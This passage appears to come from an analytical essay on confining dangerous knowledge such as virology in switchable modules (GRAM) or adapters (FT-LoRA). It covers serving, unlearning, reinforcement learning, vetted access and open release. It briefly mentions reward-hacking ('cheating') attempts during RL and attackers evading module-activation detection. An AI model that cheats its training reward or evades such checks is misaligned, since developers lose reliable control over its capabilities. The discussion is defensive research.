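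Switching profiles between users then means giving each request its own mask. If $j$ numbers the requests in a batch, the layer computes

$$h_j = E_1(x_j) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_{ij}\,E_i(x_j)$$

Adapters allow the same kind of batching. Roland and colleagues cite S-LoRA, a 2024 system that serves thousands of LoRA adapters at once. GRAM should be no harder to batch, since a module adds its output once per block, while an adapter has to correct both MLP matrices. Roland and colleagues report no serving speeds for either method.

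Switching modules in the middle of a conversation is harder because a Transformer stores intermediate results for the text so far, and these depend on which modules were on. If the virology module is turned off partway through, the server has to either recompute those results or continue from ones the module influenced.

### Adding and changing domains

Suppose a year after training, the laboratory wants the model to learn a new collection of unpublished papers. With FT-LoRA, the developer trains another adapter on the same frozen core. Training on 40 million tokens takes about 0.5% of a pre-training run and changes nothing for other customers. The only condition is that the core never learned the new domain.

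Developers have to choose and label GRAM's domains before pre-training, but they could add another later by freezing the finished core and training one more small MLP on it. This is the FT-MLP method, which performed about as well as FT-LoRA in the two-by-two test. The added module would probably also have FT-LoRA's weaknesses, such as combining badly with other modules, but nobody has tried adding one to a GRAM core.

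Mistakes take much less training to correct with adapters. Fixing the oversampling in the 5-billion-weight GRAM run, for example, would have meant repeating about 99 billion tokens of training. With FT-LoRA, the researchers could have retrained the virology adapter with about 0.5% of that training.

GRAM is more convenient than FT-LoRA when a developer decides that a confined domain is harmless after all, because the module can stay on for everyone. Merging an FT-LoRA adapter into the core would also give everyone the capability, but the other adapters were trained to correct the original core. Using one of them on the merged core is therefore the same as adding two adapters together, and Roland and colleagues got poor results when they added four together.

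### When a domain turns out to be dangerous later

Neither method helps much if the developer discovers after training that part of the core data was dangerous, such as a field of chemistry that is useful for making weapons. The core weights have already learned the field, so adding a module would not confine it. The developer can put a classifier in front of the model, filter the data and pay for another full training run, or try to make the model unlearn the field, though fine-tuning often reverses unlearning.

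Wybitul suggests a fourth option. The developer would make the old model unlearn the field, then train a new network to imitate that model (distillation). The new network would have a module for each restricted category, and examples from a category would update only that category's module. Wybitul calls the idea entirely theoretical.

Gradient routing needs labels for what each piece of text is about during training. Labelling would be a problem in distillation, where the new network copies the old one's probabilities for every possible next token. *Selective modularity* points out that at a single position, some of those probabilities may carry restricted knowledge while others are harmless, so one label can't cover them all. The agenda proposes routing groups of tokens separately, but each group then needs its own backward pass.

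The developer could also prepare by giving modules to more domains than it plans to restrict. With GRAM, the public version would normally have every module on, and the developer would switch one off if its subject began to look dangerous. This would take advantage of GRAM's ability to combine modules. But twenty modules of the usual size would add 984 million active weights to an 800-million-weight model, more than doubling the computation per token. Twenty modules as small as those in the half-label test would add only about 15%, though Roland and colleagues haven't shown that such small modules hold enough knowledge. FT-LoRA suits this plan poorly because the core would train on none of the text set aside for adapters, and the adapters don't combine well.

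### After pre-training

The GRAM and FT-LoRA models in these experiments can only continue a text. To turn one into a product, a developer would train it on example conversations (instruction tuning) and usually also use reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues didn't test either kind of training on GRAM or FT-LoRA models, and they list how to instruction-tune a GRAM model as an open question.

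Reinforcement learning could spread a confined capability because the model learns from its own output. If the virology module is on while the model writes about viruses, the answer contains some of what the module has learned, and updating the core on that answer would teach the core some virology. The developer could treat such answers as virology text and update only the module, but the core would miss whatever the answers taught about reasoning or following instructions.

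Alternatively, the developer could tune the core with every module off and leave the modules unchanged. This would keep virology out of the core, provided the conversations contained none, but the virology module might no longer work well with the core. The module learned to correct the old core's predictions and could adjust as that core changed during pre-training, but it would not adjust during this tuning. With the tuned core, it might still supply the right technical terms, or it might make the model revert to writing like a research paper when a user asks a question.

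FT-LoRA allows a simpler order of work, in which the developer tunes the filtered core first and trains the virology adapter last, with conversations mixed into the rehearsal data. The adapter takes so little compute to train that the developer could retrain it after every change to the core. However, an adapter trained mostly on papers might not learn to answer questions about them.

The closest evidence from the second half of 2026 is *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, published in October. It shows that routing can work during reinforcement learning, at least on adapters attached to a frozen model. But its method, GRAFT, confined behaviors that the model was learning or strengthening during that training. The paper doesn't show whether a capability confined during pre-training stays in its module while the core keeps changing.

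GRAFT's reinforcement learning algorithm compares each attempt with the average of other attempts at the same prompt. Attempts flagged as cheating would distort that average for the rest, so GRAFT also had to exclude them from it. Access control for virology might not need this step. A question about viruses mostly gets answers about viruses, so the label would usually belong to the prompt, and all the attempts in a group would then update the same weights.

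### Vetted access and open release

Roland and colleagues propose two uses for either method. A provider could keep the whole model on its own servers and switch on modules for authorised customers, or a developer could delete the dual-use modules and publish the remaining weights.

In the vetting system Wybitul describes, experts would sort knowledge into categories by risk, and each category would have its own check. For pathogen biology, for example, anyone could get basic knowledge, but protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for everything related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. But certificates are harder to get in some countries than in others,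 so the system could exclude legitimate researchers.

These categories are finer than GRAM's. A single virology module can't separate CRISPR protocols from surface proteins, so a provider would need several modules within one subject, where knowledge overlaps most.

Wybitul's modules also differ from GRAM's in how they are switched on. The model would learn to activate its virology module when a question needed it, and an outside program would detect this and check the user's permissions. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose its knowledge. In GRAM, the provider sets the mask and can do so based on the customer's account before a request arrives, which avoids relying on a classifier to judge the request. But an unvetted biologist isn't told that a module is missing and may get a fluent answer that is vague or wrong, whereas Wybitul's system would say which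 verification is required. A provider could add a classifier to GRAM just to give this notice, and its mistakes would be less dangerous because the missing knowledge would be unavailable anyway.

*Selective modularity* extends the idea to systems of cooperating AI agents. Each agent could have only the modules its task requires, so an agent reading virology papers would lack advanced knowledge of cyberattacks. It is an open question whether such a system would still perform well.

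Removing knowledge from the weights matters most when a model is released openly, because anyone who runs it can switch off the developer's classifiers. Mistakes are also hardest to correct after an open release. A provider that hosts its model and discovers a dangerous domain late can block requests about it the same day, but nobody can recall published weights. An attacker with the relevant papers could also teach the model the capability again. Roland and colleagues' suggestion that ablation would allow releases with "purely beneficial capabilities" is therefore too optimistic.

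### What developers do now

Roland and colleagues wrote on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in July 2026 that Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models. They also criticised existing access tiers for applying to whole models and whole accounts, so that each user gets either every capability or a model that is weaker at everything.

That criticism only partly fits practice in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes. Approved security teams can also get advanced cybersecurity capabilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so permissions vary by subject as well as by model. On Fable, the public model, the restriction applies to individual requests.

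In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find exploitable software flaws. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the model is a version of GPT-6 Astra and went first to selected customers of an access tier called Daybreak Red. By default, their requests must come from approved networks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the limited release to fears that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. It resembles FT-Full in how it is served, because the extra skill comes from further training and requires a separate model. The training adds skill to the restricted version without removing any from the public one.

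Outside controls are also becoming less disruptive. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, Help Net Security reports. Each such improvement weakens the commercial case for modules, because a developer can make it without changing pre-training.

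Complexity is another reason for developers to hesitate. Roland and colleagues concede that putting GRAM into production would take significant effort and that leading developers may prefer to avoid it. This objection is much stronger against GRAM than against FT-LoRA because GRAM changes the most expensive stage of training, and its results can depend heavily on details such as how the program groups its batches. FT-LoRA needs filtered data and then a kind of adapter that developers already know how to train and serve.

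Wybitul expects the incentive for access control to grow as models improve, because specialist knowledge becomes more valuable to professionals and more dangerous if misused. That seems right, but vetting and classifiers can meet much of that demand. Modules are worth their extra complexity mainly if attackers can regularly defeat those controls, or if the developer intends to publish the weights.
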